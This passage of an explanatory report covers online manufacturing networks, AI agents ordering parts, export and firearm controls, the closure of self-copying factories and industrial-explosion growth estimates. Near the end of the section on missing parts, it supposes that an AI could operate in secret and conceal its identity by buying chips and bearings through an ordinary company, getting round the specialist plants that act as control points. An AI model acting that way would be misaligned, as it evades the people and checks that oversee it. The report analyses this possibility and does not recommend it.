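| Chinese service | JLCPCB, PCBWay | Low prices, with circuit boards from the same company | Long-distance shipping, customs and export rules |

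These types overlap. Xometry is expanding in China, Europe and Turkey, and some Chinese services use partner factories. International delivery has become less convenient for American buyers because the United States ended duty-free entry for small parcels from China in May 2025.

### Prices, speed and human review

A small nylon print often costs roughly $10 to $50, and a single machined aluminium part commonly costs from about $50 to several hundred dollars. A large titanium part with tight tolerances can cost thousands.

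The earlier labour estimates help explain the price of machining. Suppose a shop charges $80 an hour for each hour of human work, with machine time included, and Xometry keeps its average margin of 36%. Leaving out material and shipping, the bracket would cost:

| Order | Human work per part | Payment to the shop per part | Price to the buyer per part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One part | 250 minutes | $333 | $521 |
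| Ten parts | 34 minutes | $45 | $71 |

One part costs $521 and ten cost $710, so ordering spares with the first part is cheaper than placing a second order later, unless the design is likely to change.

Advertised lead times describe the fast cases. Xometry offers machined parts "in days" and plastic mouldings in as few as five business days. A part that needs heat treatment or coating at another company can take weeks, even if machining it takes an hour.

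Neither Xometry nor Protolabs appears to publish the share of orders that staff review before production, but automatic quoting has limits. Xometry extended it to injection moulding in the United States only in late 2025 and still advertises expert engineering reviews for moulded parts. Unusual materials or very tight tolerances can also require a manual quote.

Even when software prepares the quote, someone usually reviews the design of a machined part before cutting starts. A shop has to accept the order, and its programmer has to decide how to hold the block, so only the price is instant. A simple plastic print needs less attention.

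### Xometry's share of the market

Xometry's revenue rose 40% to $252 million in the third quarter of 2026, and its active buyers rose 20% to 93,812 (Byerly, 2026, *What Xometry (XMTR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). It was the company's first profitable quarter under standard US accounting rules, with net income of $1.9 million.

Xometry's chief executive, Sanjeev Singh Sahni, said the company had captured less than 1% of a $275 billion market. Its marketplace brought in $238 million of the quarter's revenue, or about $950 million a year at that rate, which is about 0.35% of that market. The $275 billion is Xometry's own estimate and includes injection moulding, die casting and sheet-metal work as well as machining and 3D printing, so it overstates the market for machines that need no product-specific tooling.

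Most suppliers probably don't depend on Xometry. In 2025 its marketplace revenue was about $630 million, or $126,000 per active supplier. After Xometry's 36% margin, the average supplier received at most about $81,000, less than many American shops would spend to employ one skilled machinist. Some shops surely earn much more, but a typical supplier can refuse an unattractive order without risking its business.

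The network also reaches only a small share of the world's CNC machines. If each active supplier had ten, Xometry would have access to about 50,000, or 0.7% of the estimated 7 million.

### Orders placed by software

A program can place an order in three main ways. It can operate a website as a person would, go through a company's purchasing system, or use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests directly to another.

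Ordering parts through an API is most practical for 3D printing. Craftcloud, a price-comparison service for 3D printing, and Slant 3D, an American printer farm, have offered APIs that let software upload a model, get a price and order the part. An online shop can use such an API to have a product printed whenever a customer buys it. An AI agent that can write code could also use it.

For machined parts, the best-documented link is between Xometry and corporate purchasing systems. An employee opens Xometry from inside the company's system, configures the parts and sends the basket back for approval. In the third quarter of 2026, Xometry added automatic purchase orders and invoices to this link for US customers. Byerly reports that the link works with more than 220 purchasing systems, including Coupa, SAP Ariba and Microsoft Dynamics.

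The company's approval rules then determine whether a person has to act. If the system automatically approves purchases below $1,000, an agent with permission to use it could buy the $521 bracket without asking anyone. If a manager has to approve every new design, the agent can prepare the order but not place it. In either case, the purchasing link doesn't check whether the part is worth buying.

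There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent designing a machined part, choosing a supplier and paying for it all without human approval. Such orders may still have happened, since an agent's purchase order can look just like an employee's. Agents that use a web browser can fill in ordinary order forms, so the main barriers are access to an account, authority to spend money and the network's rules.

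Suppliers are preparing for more AI customers. Sahni said Xometry's rebuilt website supports "AI-native workflows", though that could mean anything from better search to autonomous buying. Xometry also warns investors that autonomous AI could make its marketplace less attractive or obsolete. For example, agents could contact hundreds of shops directly, compare their offers and do the paperwork that buyers now pay Xometry to handle.

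Electronics purchasing is moving in the same direction. Luminovo, a German software company, opened its quoting and procurement platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot in November 2026. According to Evertiq's *Luminovo opens its supply chain platform to AI assistants* (2026), a manufacturer's staff will be able to ask an assistant ordinary questions about the company's supply-chain data and create their own tools from it. This access could help an agent choose what to buy, but doesn't by itself permit it to order.

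Before buying anything, an AI agent designing the bracket could request instant quotes for 20 versions and learn that a deep pocket with tight corners costs more than a shallow one. Language models improved their machining programs after receiving specific error reports from a simulator, and manufacturability warnings could provide similar feedback on designs. The agent would still need to calculate or test whether the cheaper bracket was strong enough.

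### Checks on customers and exports

A network normally needs an account, a delivery address and a way to collect payment. Xometry processes payments through Stripe, an online payments company, and also accepts cheques and bank transfers. It has policies on money laundering, trade sanctions, export controls and illegal activity, and outside companies handle some of the checks. Xometry acknowledges that these measures may not always work.

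A valid company account shows who is responsible for an order, but not whether a bracket will go into a farm machine or a missile. For some products, networks therefore ask the buyer to declare whether the design falls under export controls.

In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence products and the technical data needed to make them. Showing a controlled drawing to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if the drawing never leaves the country. Separate rules cover many civilian products with possible military uses.

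An online network that looks for the cheapest supplier worldwide can break these rules just by sending a drawing abroad for a quote, before anyone makes a part. In June 2022 the US Commerce Department suspended the export privileges of three connected companies in North Carolina for 180 days. It alleged that they had sent customers' drawings for satellite, rocket and defence prototypes to China for 3D printing without authorisation. In 2023 the printer maker 3D Systems agreed to a $20 million civil penalty in a State Department case that partly concerned technical data that Quickparts, its former on-demand business, had sent to China.

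Xometry advertises that it is ITAR-registered, meaning on record with the State Department as a maker, exporter or broker of defence products. Registration doesn't authorise every order, and the network still has to send controlled designs only to eligible suppliers. An AI agent that gave the wrong answer on an export form could therefore expose its owner and the network to penalties.

The case for these controls is that detailed knowledge of how to make a part can be as valuable to a foreign weapons programme as the part itself. The controls also slow down lawful work. A satellite company may have to wait for an approved domestic shop even when a foreign shop has an idle machine, and a careful network may refuse a harmless design because determining its legal status would cost more than the order is worth.

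### Firearm files and printers

US federal law allows many people to make a gun for their own use, but anyone in the business of making firearms needs a federal licence. Some states are stricter. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits and unfinished parts as firearms. An on-demand service therefore can't treat a regulated firearm component like any other metal part, and many services ban or restrict weapons in their terms.

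Recent measures apply variously to the people who make guns, the files they use and the machines themselves:

| Measure | Main provision | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undetectable Firearms Act | Bans guns that security screening can't detect | Federal law, which Congress extended to 2031 |
| New Jersey's 2018 law | Restricts giving firearm-printing files to unlicensed people | State law |
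| California AB 1263 | Expands liability for knowingly helping people make guns illegally | Signed into law in October 2025 |
| 3D Printed Gun Safety Act | Would ban posting certain firearm-making files online | Bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025 |
| New York governor's proposal | Would require technology that blocks printers from making guns | Proposed in January 2026 |
| California AB 2047 | Would require printers to have approved firearm-detection software | Bill introduced in February 2026 |

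Printer users objected to the New York proposal partly because its definition of a 3D printer was broad enough to include some CNC machines. Such a requirement would affect job shops that have nothing to do with firearms.

Supporters of checking files at the printer argue that someone can make a gun at home with no serial number and without the background check a licensed dealer would carry out. Police may struggle to trace the gun after a crime. Checking the file could stop production before the gun exists, whereas ordinary criminal law often takes effect only after someone has made or used it.

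Critics answer that it is hard to tell what a part is for from its shape. A metal tube might be part of a gun, a bicycle or a hydraulic cylinder, and many mechanisms contain similar springs, pins and brackets. Software can recognise a close copy of a known weapon component more easily than it can work out the purpose of an unfamiliar part. Owners also object to paying for software that inspects every file they print.

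False alarms are a serious problem when offences are rare. Suppose a screening program checks a million designs, of which 20 are for illegal weapons. If it catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will produce 19 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 250 would be correct.

An online network can handle those alarms better than a printer can, because its staff can review them. At five minutes each, all 5,000 would take about 420 hours, a modest amount of work for a million designs. Staff could also consider the customer's business, the material and the rest of the order, and ask the customer for an explanation. A printer that refuses every flagged file lacks this information and would block thousands of lawful parts.

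### Buying skilled labour along with machine time

For most buyers, a network's main advantage over buying a mill is access to workers. The one-off bracket takes about four hours of human work, which a buyer can get for a few hundred dollars without recruiting a machinist, stocking cutters or learning how to hold the part. An AI with an account and a budget could do the same if it can produce a sound CAD model and an adequate drawing.

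Apart from price, the main drawback for the buyer is delay. If a design needs five versions and each takes seven days to arrive, the work takes 35 days. A well-equipped workshop that can make and test one version a day would finish in five. The buyer could order all five versions at once and test them a week later, but that costs more and works only if the later designs don't depend on the results of the first test.

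The buyer also depends on a shop's willingness to take the job. A shop may refuse a part because the price is too low, the tolerance is too tight or another customer is more important. Its staff may also question a suspicious design, a check that someone using their own machine wouldn't face. But staff can't judge much from an ordinary bracket, and their main job is to make the part correctly, not to investigate the customer.

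Very large orders would be much harder to overlook. An AI that spent $1 billion a year on parts through Xometry would more than double the marketplace's current volume. Xometry would have to find many more willing shops, and those shops would need more machines, materials and machinists before they could deliver.

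## What these machines cannot make for themselves

A shop with good mills, lathes and grinders could make many of another mill's parts, but it would have to buy the iron castings, bearings, magnets and electronics. This dependence matters for forecasts in which automated factories build more automated factories until output doubles every year. Such growth requires a whole economy of mines, power stations and specialist plants to expand together, because one missing component can keep an otherwise complete machine from working.

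### The parts of a mill

The table divides up a vertical mill weighing 4 tonnes. The masses are rough figures for illustration.

| Part | Mass | What a general machine shop could make | What it would need from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, column and table | 3,000 kg | The accurate surfaces | Castings from an iron foundry |
| Enclosure | 400 kg | All of it, with sheet-metal equipment | Steel sheet |
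| Coolant system, pipes and cables | 200 kg | Tanks and fittings | Wire, rubber and plastics |
| Ball screws and guide rails | 150 kg | Crude substitutes | Heat treatment and specialist grinding |
| Spindle and bearings | 100 kg | The shaft and housing | Bearings |
| Motors | 100 kg | Housings, shafts and windings | Copper wire, electrical steel and magnets |
| Drives, sensors and controller | 50 kg | The cabinet | Chips and other electronics |

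Cast iron suits machine frames because it is cheap and stiff and damps vibration. A shop without a foundry could weld a frame from steel plate or cast one from crushed stone and epoxy resin, but it would depend on a steelworks or a chemical plant for the materials. It would also need some machines larger than the ones it is copying, because a mill whose table travels 760 mm can't machine a two-metre base in one clamping.

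A copied machine also tends to inherit the errors of the machine that made it. Toolmakers solved this problem long ago with methods that don't rely on an accurate machine, such as making flat plates in sets of three. Two plates can fit each other perfectly even if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, but three can fit in every pairing and orientation only if all are flat. A worker coats the plates with dye, rubs them together, scrapes off the high spots and repeats. Builders of precise machine tools still scrape some sliding surfaces by hand.

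A ball screw turns a motor's rotation into straight-line movement. Steel balls roll in the groove between the screw and its nut, so there is very little friction or play. A good screw is accurate to about 20 µm over 300 mm. To achieve this, makers harden the steel and then grind the thread on a specialised machine in a temperature-controlled room. An ordinary lathe can cut a plain screw, but a mill built with one would be less accurate and wear faster.

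Bearings are harder to replace. The balls in a precision bearing must be round to within about a quarter of a micrometre. Factories press blanks from wire, harden them, and then grind and polish thousands at a time between grooved plates. A general machine shop has no equipment that can do this.

A shop could wind its own motors if it bought insulated copper wire and thin sheets of electrical steel. Many machine tool motors also use neodymium magnets. Magnets of this type that must work at high temperatures contain 2% to 4% dysprosium, a metal that comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on how fast an automated economy could grow. Ferrite magnets contain neither metal but have about a tenth of the energy product, a standard measure of magnet strength. Induction motors need no magnets but are usually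 heavier for the same power.

The electronics are the hardest part to make. The drives need power transistors, the position sensors often use finely marked glass scales, and the controller needs processors and memory. The chips don't have to be the latest type, but even an old chip factory uses ultra-pure silicon, many special chemicals and lithography machines that very few companies can build. Numerical control is possible without chips, since MIT's 1952 mill used vacuum tubes and relays. However, such a controller would be far bulkier and less capable, and a machine shop can't make vacuum tubes with its ordinary equipment either.

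A working mill also uses up cutting tools and coolant. Most modern cutters are made of tungsten carbide grains bound with cobalt. Factories press the mixed powders into shape, heat them to about 1,400 °C and grind the result with diamond wheels. A shop could grind its own cutters from tool steel, but those cutters would have to cut several times more slowly. Coolant is mostly water, with oils, emulsifiers and rust inhibitors from chemical plants.

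### Measuring closure

Closure is the share of a production system's own parts and inputs that the system can make itself. Measured by mass, it is:

closure = mass of the parts the system can make / total mass of the parts

If the example shop had a foundry and treated iron and steel sheet as raw materials, it could make the frame and enclosure, and its closure would be at least 3,400 / 4,000, or 85%. If it could make everything except the chips, which together weigh perhaps 100 grams, its closure would exceed 99.99%, but the mill still couldn't move without the chips.

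The closure percentage would depend on whether one counts parts or adds up their prices, and on what one includes. A shop that can make every part of a mill from bought steel has full closure for parts but none for steel, electricity or the machines in the steelworks.

The RepRap project shows how useful a system with low closure can be. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started it in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print its own parts. Early designs could print about half of their parts by number, not counting fasteners. Builders had to buy the motors, electronics, heated nozzle and metal rods, and assemble the printer by hand. They called the bought parts "vitamins", after the nutrients a body needs but can't make.

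RepRap printers could not make all their own parts, but they spread to thousands of users because the missing parts were cheap and easy to order. The project shows that a partly self-copying machine can multiply within an industrial economy, but it provides little evidence about whether one could multiply without that economy. Companies that sold later printers based on these designs often replaced the printed parts with metal or moulded ones, which were quicker to make in large numbers.

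In the summer of 1980, a study team sponsored by NASA designed a much more ambitious system. A "seed" factory weighing about 100 tonnes would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build a copy of itself in about a year. Later writers usually quote a closure figure of 90% to 96% for it, which means Earth would have to send 4 to 10 tonnes of parts for each copy, mainly light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and precision bearings. Nobody built the factory, so these are design estimates.

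Even at 96% closure, the imports needed each year grow as fast as the number of factories being built. If the number of lunar factories doubled every year for ten years, one seed would become 1,024 factories. The 1,023 new ones would need about 4,100 to 10,200 tonnes of imports in total, half of it in the final year. The factories could not keep doubling every year unless the supply from Earth did too.

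The team also recognised that a factory has to make enough of each part, and fast enough. A shop that can produce one ball screw a month has closure for ball screws in one sense, but it can't make enough of them to build ten mills a month.

In 2021 Borgue and Hein proposed a less ambitious design, a small space probe that could reproduce about 70% of its own mass and would carry its microchips from Earth.

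### When a part is missing

A shortage of a critical part doesn't always stop production for long. In 1943 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, a town that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. German industry drew on its stocks, bought bearings from Sweden and redesigned equipment to use fewer. The US government's postwar survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

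The same measures would be of limited help to an automated economy. Stocks that would last a year at steady output would last about nine months if output were doubling every year. Redesign is also easier for a bearing than for a processor, which has no simple mechanical substitute.

How much a system must be able to make for itself depends on whom it can trade with. A single machine shop makes very little of what it uses and relies on the wider world economy for the rest. An AI with money and willing suppliers could order chips and bearings like any other customer. If suppliers refused, or if it wanted to operate in secret, it would need its own sources. The specialist plants that make these parts are therefore possible points of control, although an AI could conceal its identity by buying through an ordinary company.

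### A doubling time from two numbers

The best-known forecasts of self-expanding industry consider whole economies, which can make a much larger share of their own inputs than a workshop can. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a feedback loop in which AI-directed factories build more and better factories. They expect machines in many factories to make parts for one another, rather than a single robot to copy itself.

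Their main estimate compares the capital in American manufacturing with the value it produces each year. The essay gives these as "$5.4bn" and "$2.6bn" for 2022, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles the national accounts. Both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), which uses BEA data, puts manufacturing's value added at $2,684.5 billion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a data company's copy of a BEA table, puts its fixed assets at $5,464 billion. The calculation is then:

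$5.46 trillion of capital / $2.68 trillion a year = 2.0 years

At this rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce new capital worth as much as its existing capital. A table in the essay inverts the formula, but the worked examples use it correctly.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the doubling time. It would be longer because large factories often take more than a year to build, and because the calculation leaves out human labour, roughly half of the total cost. They think running factories day and night would more than make up for the labour cost, and that better decisions by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about one year or less.

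As a check, *The Industrial Explosion* estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its price. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. Including the cost of building new robot factories raises this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year. The essay gives this method less weight and describes itself as a rough research note. The appendix to the LessWrong version ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

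The two-year figure is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out anything the new factories produce before the whole stock has doubled. If every new machine started work immediately and all its output went into more machines, capital would grow at 49% a year and double in 1.4 years.

### What the ratio leaves out

Value added is an industry's output minus the goods and services it buys from others. If a machine builder pays $60 for castings, motors and electricity and sells the finished machine for $100, its value added is $40. The builder can't double production unless its suppliers do too. Many of them, including mines, power stations and railways, are outside manufacturing, so the $5.4 trillion doesn't include their capital.

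Some suppliers are also abroad. The US Department of Commerce's *Made in America* (2024) found that domestic content made up 80% of American manufacturers' gross output in 2022, with the other fifth coming from other countries. Measured by value, even the American economy is far from supplying everything its manufacturers need. The calculation doesn't cover imported final goods, so it may also miss the Japanese lathes and German grinders that American factories use.

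The ratio also treats all factories as if they could make capital goods, but a bakery can't build a lathe, however cheap its labour becomes. Machinery makers held only 6% of manufacturing's capital in 2022. CEIC lists their fixed assets at $328 billion, compared with $528 billion for makers of food, drink and tobacco.

The calculation also omits wear. If 8% of the capital wore out each year, replacing it would take $437 billion of the $2.68 trillion. If the rest were reinvested immediately, the doubling time would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 years.

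At least one error makes the simple ratio too high rather than too low. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Fixed Asset Archive* (2026) counts software and songs as fixed assets, alongside buildings and machines. If a quarter of manufacturing's recorded capital weren't physical, excluding it would lower the ratio from 2.0 years to 1.5.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that only a small part of today's capital makes more capital, and that factories need human operators. They also warn that the slowest-improving type of equipment could hold back the rest. The ratio shows that machines can produce their own value in a few years rather than decades, but it can't show whether the economy could produce the right machines.

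### Counting the suppliers

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses a method that includes most of the missing suppliers. Government input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. Combined with data on equipment and wear, they show how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. For an economy with one product, the rule would be:

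output = inputs used up + worn-out capital replaced + growth rate × capital

Suppose such an economy makes $100 of machines a year, uses $45 of them as inputs and $10 to replace worn-out ones, and has $150 of capital. It has $45 left to invest, so it can grow by 30% a year and double in 2.3 years. Binder solves the same problem for 398 American industries at once and finds the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth. The table gives the doubling time after each added complication.

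| What the calculation includes | Current operating hours | Round-the-clock staffing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in installing equipment and buildings | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

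These figures assume full automation but otherwise unchanged production methods. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows the methods to change and gives a central estimate of four to eight months, before accounting for consumption.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output would rise 16-fold, from 1.1% today to 17.1%, and that of primary metals would rise 11-fold. By the earlier estimates, the world has about 7.4 million CNC machines and builds about 493,000 a year. To double the stock in a year and replace worn-out machines, builders would have to make about 7.9 million, or 16 times current output.

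The change would therefore take time. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the machine tools needed to build more robots are in short supply. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* likewise notes that even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, factories would still have to make them out of real components.

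Existing machines could cut for many more hours a day, so machining capacity may not be the tightest limit on building new ones. If the metal parts of one mill need 500 hours of cutting, a single machine working 20 hours a day could finish them in 25 days. Foundries, bearing plants and electronics factories would have to match that pace.

The input-output method could miss shortages at those plants because it treats each industry's capital as interchangeable, so it can group a thread-grinding machine for ball screws with many other kinds of machinery. Binder gives lead times of weeks for standard equipment but over a year for some specialised items. The model does include average delays: with round-the-clock staffing and a six-month wait for buildings, raising the average wait for equipment from nothing to six months lowers growth from 68% to 58% a year. But a factory missing one specialised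 grinder may produce no ball screws, whatever the average wait.

The model also assumes that the country doesn't trade, which answers the objection about imports only if America could make the imported goods itself using methods already in its tables. Similar calculations for other rich countries, leaving out two with distorted data, give doubling times with free labour of between 1.0 year in France and 1.8 years in Germany. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one country's accounts, but each of these countries relies on specialist equipment from others.

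### Raw materials and energy

Several LessWrong readers objected that factories can't expand without raw materials and energy. One argued that Davidson and Hadshar's essay ignored basic economics, because a surge in demand would sharply raise the prices of these inputs. In the essay, Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. Another reader replied that limited land kept growth very slow for most of history.

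Another objection was that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can generate the energy needed to make as many new ones. A third reader accepted this as a limit on current panels but not on future technology, pointing out that duckweed, a small water plant, can double in days.

Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow the whole economy. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over, and switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. This is a good reply to the claim that limits on minerals would stop growth altogether, but it is less convincing for critical materials needed in small quantities. Dysprosium, for example, is a tiny part of mining costs, but to get more of it producers would have to process 50 to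 100 times its mass in other rare earths.

### The work that needs hands

Binder has also estimated how much of the labour in a self-expanding economy would need a physical body. Binder divided the occupations such an economy would use into tasks, with a US government database of job activities, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

| Kind of task | Share of labour |
| --- | --- |
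| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | Over half |
| Operating machines such as vehicles and cranes | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Moving and handling things | 33% |

About half of the manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors or on building sites, and 18% is in maintenance, repair and some installation. That last group makes up about 6% of all labour. Binder expects factory work to be the easiest to automate, because engineers can design the building and the product to suit the robots. The argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any remote job as well as a person. Binder doesn't think AGI exists yet.

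Much of the setup and finishing work described in earlier sections belongs in the 33%. Building a mill also requires people to scrape and align the sliding surfaces, lead cables and hoses through the frame, and wire the control cabinet. After delivery, someone has to level the machine and test its accuracy again. Cables are especially difficult for robots to handle because they bend unpredictably, and no machine yet routes a complete wiring harness.

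Binder guesses that if everything had to run without people today, a few percent of tasks would be impossible, mainly handling cables and working by feel where a camera can't see. Part of the proposed solution is to change the product. A mill could have plug-in modules that slide onto locating pins, so that a robot would never have to thread a wire through the frame. When something broke, the robot could swap the whole module and send the old one to a bench for repair. This would work best for new machines, because the millions already in use have bolts and cables placed for human hands.

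A small share of tasks can still be essential, just as 100 grams of chips are essential to a 4-tonne mill. Binder replies that people could do whatever the machines couldn't. If only one task in 20 still needed a person, the workers freed from the other 19 could support a 20-fold increase in production. This argument is strong if the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could watch workers through cameras and microphones and guide them as they work. Hadrian says it trains factory staff in 30 days, which fits this idea, although experts still lead its operations.

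Hand scraping would be harder to staff because it takes years to master, but the number of workers needed might be manageable. If each new mill needed ten hours of scraping, building 7.9 million a year would take 79 million hours, or about 40,000 full-time workers. Training them would be a large programme, but they would make up a tiny fraction of the workforce. A further tenfold increase in output would require about 400,000.

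Whether companies and governments would choose to build such an economy is a separate question. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) to the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder argues that regulation would probably only delay it, since any country that allowed the robots would become much richer within a few years and others would feel pressure to follow. But such a country would still need to import bearings, chips and specialised machine tools until it had built its own plants, so the countries that make them could slow it down by refusing to sell.

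## Flexible machines compared with task-specific robots

An expanding industry would need to shape parts and to move and assemble them. CNC machines and printers do the first job and industrial robots mostly do the second, so an AI would seldom have to choose between them. The closest alternative to a robot is usually a paid worker, while the closest alternatives to a mill are moulds and presses, which make a single design far more cheaply once they exist.

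### What makes a robot task-specific

The standards body ISO defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). By that definition, a robot arm is as general-purpose as a mill. The owner makes the arm task-specific by fitting a gripper for one part, building fixtures that hold the part in a known place, fencing off the area and programming a fixed series of movements.

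This work, called integration, usually costs more than the arm. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*, an essay that favours industrial arms over humanoid robots, explains that every item on the line has to reach the robot in the same position and orientation. Müller (2025) writes in *World Robotics 2025* that small companies often lack the engineering skills to arrange this, and that the supply of specialist integration firms is "quite often the bottleneck".

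| Equipment | Main work | What a new product requires | Number in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNC machines | Shaping parts | A new program, workholding and sometimes new cutters | About 7 million (rough estimate) |
| Robot arms | Moving, joining and assembling parts | A new program and often a new gripper and fixtures | 5 million |
| Dedicated machinery | Making one product or part | New tooling or a new machine | No known count |

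Müller puts the number of industrial robots at 4.66 million in 2024. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that it reached 5 million in 2025. Electronics makers installed 24% of the new robots in 2024 and carmakers 23%. Both industries make huge numbers of nearly identical products, so they can spread the integration cost over many units.

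Manufacturers do reassign some robots to new tasks. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, reprogrammed robots to switch from fitting home buttons to installing microchips, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026). A Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, makes 1,500 variants of its machine controllers on highly automated lines. But the Foxconn robots still placed small components in electronics, and the Siemens variants belong to one product family.

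General Motors made an earlier attempt at flexibility in the 1980s, when it tried to run a Michigan factory without people. Its robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and the company eventually closed the plant.

Robots are still difficult to use in job shops. Gupta (2025) notes in *Embodied AI for Smart Robotic Cells in Manufacturing Applications* that factories making many different products need to switch parts within minutes, which leaves no time for a person to reprogram the robot. They also need very reliable robots. If a part takes 200 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it makes two errors per part on average. For 99% of parts to be free of errors, the robot could fail at no more than about one step in 20,000.

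### When dedicated machinery pays for itself

The earlier cost formula also shows when a company should stop using a mill or printer and buy a mould. Let F be the fixed cost of starting production and c the cost of each further part, with d for dedicated machinery and f for a flexible machine. The two methods cost the same when:

n* = (Fd − Ff) / (cf − cd)

Suppose a mould costs $20,000 and then makes parts for $1 each, while a flexible machine costs $300 to prepare and makes the same parts for $40 each. The break-even quantity n* is then 19,700 / 39, or about 505 parts.

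| Parts | Flexible machine | Mould |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $340 | $20,001 |
| 100 | $4,300 | $20,100 |
| 505 | $20,500 | $20,505 |
| 10,000 | $400,300 | $30,000 |

Automatic programming would barely change the break-even point, n*. If it cut the flexible machine's fixed cost from $300 to $50, n* would rise only to 512. Halving the $40 cost per part, perhaps by running the machine overnight, would raise n* to 1,037.

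Better machining can also make moulding more competitive, because toolmakers use CNC machines to make moulds. If AI cut a mould's price from $20,000 to $5,000, n* would fall to about 121 parts. An AI that got better at running mills might therefore use them more to make moulds and less to make products directly.

The formula leaves out time. If the mould takes six weeks to make, a mill that produces 20 parts a day will have made 840 before moulding can start. A buyer who needs parts urgently may start with the mill and switch to moulding when the mould is ready.

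### Machines that make specialised machines

A flexible machine may matter most for the equipment it can help build. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that an automated economy would use AI to design specialised production machines. CNC machines and printers would make the unusual parts for these machines, which would then make products in volume. In his view, the economy wouldn't consist of humanoid robots building more humanoid robots.

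Drexler's main argument is a comparison between robots and devices that each make a single motion. Suppose a product needs 1,000 motions, and a $50,000 robot makes one motion a second. Each robot takes 1,000 seconds to finish a product, so 1,000 robots working in parallel finish one product a second and cost $50 million. A line of 1,000 simple devices could replace them, with each device performing one of the motions on every product that passes. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line costs $500,000 and finishes ten products a second, which is 1,000 times the robots' output per dollar.

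These ratios are assumed, not measured, and the line reaches its full advantage only if there is demand for the roughly 315 million products it would make each year. Ten robots would cost the same $500,000 and make about 315,000, so the robots are cheaper for any smaller number, even before counting the work of designing the line's 1,000 devices. Any of those devices could also fail. If each stopped once every 10,000 hours, one would stop about every ten hours.

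Drexler writes that CNC machines and printers can make the unique parts "with minimal labor" if someone programs them in detail, and that automating the programming is usually straightforward for designs that suit the tools. The recent programming tests partly support the claim about automation. "Minimal labor" is too optimistic for a single part, given the setup and finishing that people still do.

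But that labour would cost little compared with the line's output. If each of the 1,000 devices needs five custom parts, and each part takes 130 minutes of human work even after AI has done the programming, the total is about 10,800 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. That is about an eighth of a second per product across 315 million products.

Someone also has to put the line together. Drexler considers this one of the hardest tasks to automate and one of the least important, because it happens only once for each line. This is a good argument for an economy that builds new lines occasionally, but a weaker one if the economy doubles every year or so, because building machines would then be a large part of all work. Drexler's answer is to mass-produce the production machines as well, with people helping where necessary.

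Drexler dismisses humanoids in factories as costly, clumsy and slow. One robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Policy Gradients also says the human shape is unlikely to be the best for most factory tasks, but describes a temporary use for it. Existing factories have walkways, controls and conveyor belts that suit human bodies, so a humanoid could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the factory. The essay compares this to the first factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout, and gained little until engineers redesigned the building.

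A job shop is a good candidate for such a replacement because few owners would rebuild all their existing vices, tool racks and control panels for a robot. A humanoid that could fit soft jaws, clear chips and press the start button would make millions of existing mills more useful, even if it worked slowly.

### Language models that operate robots

General-purpose language models have become much better at controlling robots in the past few months. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests in which models did kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, with a simulated arm. When the models moved the arm directly, they succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. They did far better when supervising a robot policy, a separate neural network trained to control the arm, but the policy did better still on its own.

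OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control test, ahead of models built for robots. It chose the gripper's target positions directly.

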